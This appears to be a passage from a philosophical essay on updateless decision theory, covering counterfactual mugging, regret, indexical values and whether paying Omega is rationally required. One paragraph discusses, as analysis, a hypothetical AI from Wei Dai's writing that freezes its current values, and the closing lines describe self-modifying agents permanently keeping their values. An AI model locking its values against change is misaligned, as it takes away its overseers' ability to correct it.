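If utilities may depend on anything, one can make almost any behaviour look rational. Koch and colleagues illustrate this with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If utility depends only on the money received, and receiving nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000) and the second requires the opposite. If utility also depends on regret about what the other gamble would have paid, both choices maximise expected utility for some strengths of regret.

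That may well be a good account of what people feel. But Doody warns in a footnote that describing outcomes finely enough to make someone count as coherent can mean attributing concerns to her that we find hard to understand. The concern that would make a person behave exactly like an updateless agent may be one of these. It extends to branches she knows never occurred, in proportion to their former odds, and nobody proposed it until after Nesov had published his example. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's to 13 August. Dai says, however, that anthropic reasoning first led him towards updatelessness, so he did not design his utility function merely to get the $100 paid.

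Doody's own theory is a useful comparison because he too replaces an apparent rule of reason with a desire, in his case to tell a flattering story about ourselves and hide what would spoil it. Besides his two game shows, he points out that people who depend on cooperation have reason to seem predictable and not prone to losing bets, and he cites psychological research suggesting that the desire moves us even in private. His hypothesis could therefore be refuted by evidence unrelated to the cases it was meant to explain.

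One can hold a concern for unrealised branches to the same standard. A person who gives the heads branch a weight of 1 should be sorry to learn that a thief would have taken her winnings had the coin landed heads. She should also take more trouble over large unrealised gains than over small ones. Some people do seem to react in this way. A driver who fell asleep at the wheel but got home safely may be haunted by the crash he didn't have, although perhaps he is troubled by his actual recklessness instead. If a person has such reactions, her concern for unrealised branches is a natural explanation of why she pays Omega. If she has none and pays because she thinks it is rational, saying that she has this concern only restates her judgement as a preference.

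The desire Doody describes would not by itself make anyone pay. Handing over $100 after losing the toss hides nothing, and it might even advertise the bad luck. He also claims that the desire is inescapable for social creatures, which would explain why nearly everyone feels the pull of the norms he discusses. The same can't be claimed of concern for the heads branch, because many people refuse to pay.

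### The case for a requirement

Someone who thinks everyone ought to pay, whatever they care about, can start with what agents endorse on reflection. Before the toss, an agent who expects Omega to judge her correctly would choose to be someone who pays, and an agent with indexical values who could rewrite herself would remove whatever would make her refuse. The policy of paying also has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, according to the prior. Finally, if the heads and tails versions of her have the same values and the same prior, they will agree on the best policy, so an agent who refuses is in conflict with herself, though neither version could identify anything they disagree about.

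Someone who refuses to pay can grant that she would have endorsed paying beforehand, and that the expected gain was $4,950. She can most easily reject the claim that the two versions of her want the same thing. If each wants money for herself, they agree only as two siblings do when both say "I want the last slice". If she does not have indexical values, and would value a dollar equally whichever branch turned out to be real, she has to deny instead that she should still rank her acts by the prior once she knows how the coin landed.

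A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* argues that the first way out is a failure of rationality. On this view, it always makes sense to precommit to care about one's copies, and a conflict between copies is like the conflict between an impatient person's present and future selves. The commenter thinks rational agents should settle both by internal negotiation and end up with one coherent set of values. This is plausible while the parties still have something to exchange. After the coin lands tails, though, the version of you that would have won has nothing to offer for your $100. Both sides stood to gain from an agreement only before the toss, when neither knew the result, and someone who refuses to pay denies that she must keep reasoning from that earlier position.

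Reflection after the toss doesn't help the defender much either. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers an AI of his third design that judges its decision theory by that same theory. It would freeze its current values, because keeping them fixed serves them best. If it does this after the coin lands tails, the frozen values give the heads branch no weight. It would then pay in games whose coin has not yet landed, but not in this one.

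A person could instead decide that she was wrong to change her values in response to observations, and return to her earlier ones. But Dai notes that someone who returns to the values she had before her first observation is no longer selfish at all. If she ought to do this because values should not change as one learns more, the requirement is diachronic. If she ought to do it because favouring oneself is wrong in any case, the requirement is synchronic, but it is an ethical one, and meeting it would take much more than giving up $100.

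Dai is undecided whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them, or perhaps keep a decision theory that looks irrational. A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* suggests that updating may be correct for those who have indexical values, but leaves open whether it is correct to have them. The commenter finds it odd that, if so, very few agents would ever get this right, and only at very few moments, because agents able to modify themselves would have stopped updating long ago.

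Not every agent would want to become updateless, either. In a case on Dai's list of open problems, random pairs from a large population play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Nearly everyone follows an updateless theory and cooperates, but a few are causal reasoners whom nobody can identify. With the twins' payoffs, a causal reasoner who meets a cooperator gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing, so the causal reasoners do better and do not want to change. One reply was that an agent always benefits when others wrongly believe that its choice is tied to theirs, much as it benefits from being able to cheat undetected. That seems right, but it means the argument from reflection holds only for agents whose way of reasoning others can detect.

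Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote the work on open-minded updatelessness, separates three questions: whether updatelessness is normatively compelling, whether people should build an updateless AI, and whether agents will adopt it. An engineer can answer the second without settling the first. If she gives a system a utility function over whole histories, with no indexical values, then ranking policies by the prior is a way for that system to pursue what it values. What agents would do if they could modify themselves bears on the third question. If Dai is right, selfish agents with that ability would often use it to become updateless from that moment on, each permanently keeping the values it had then.
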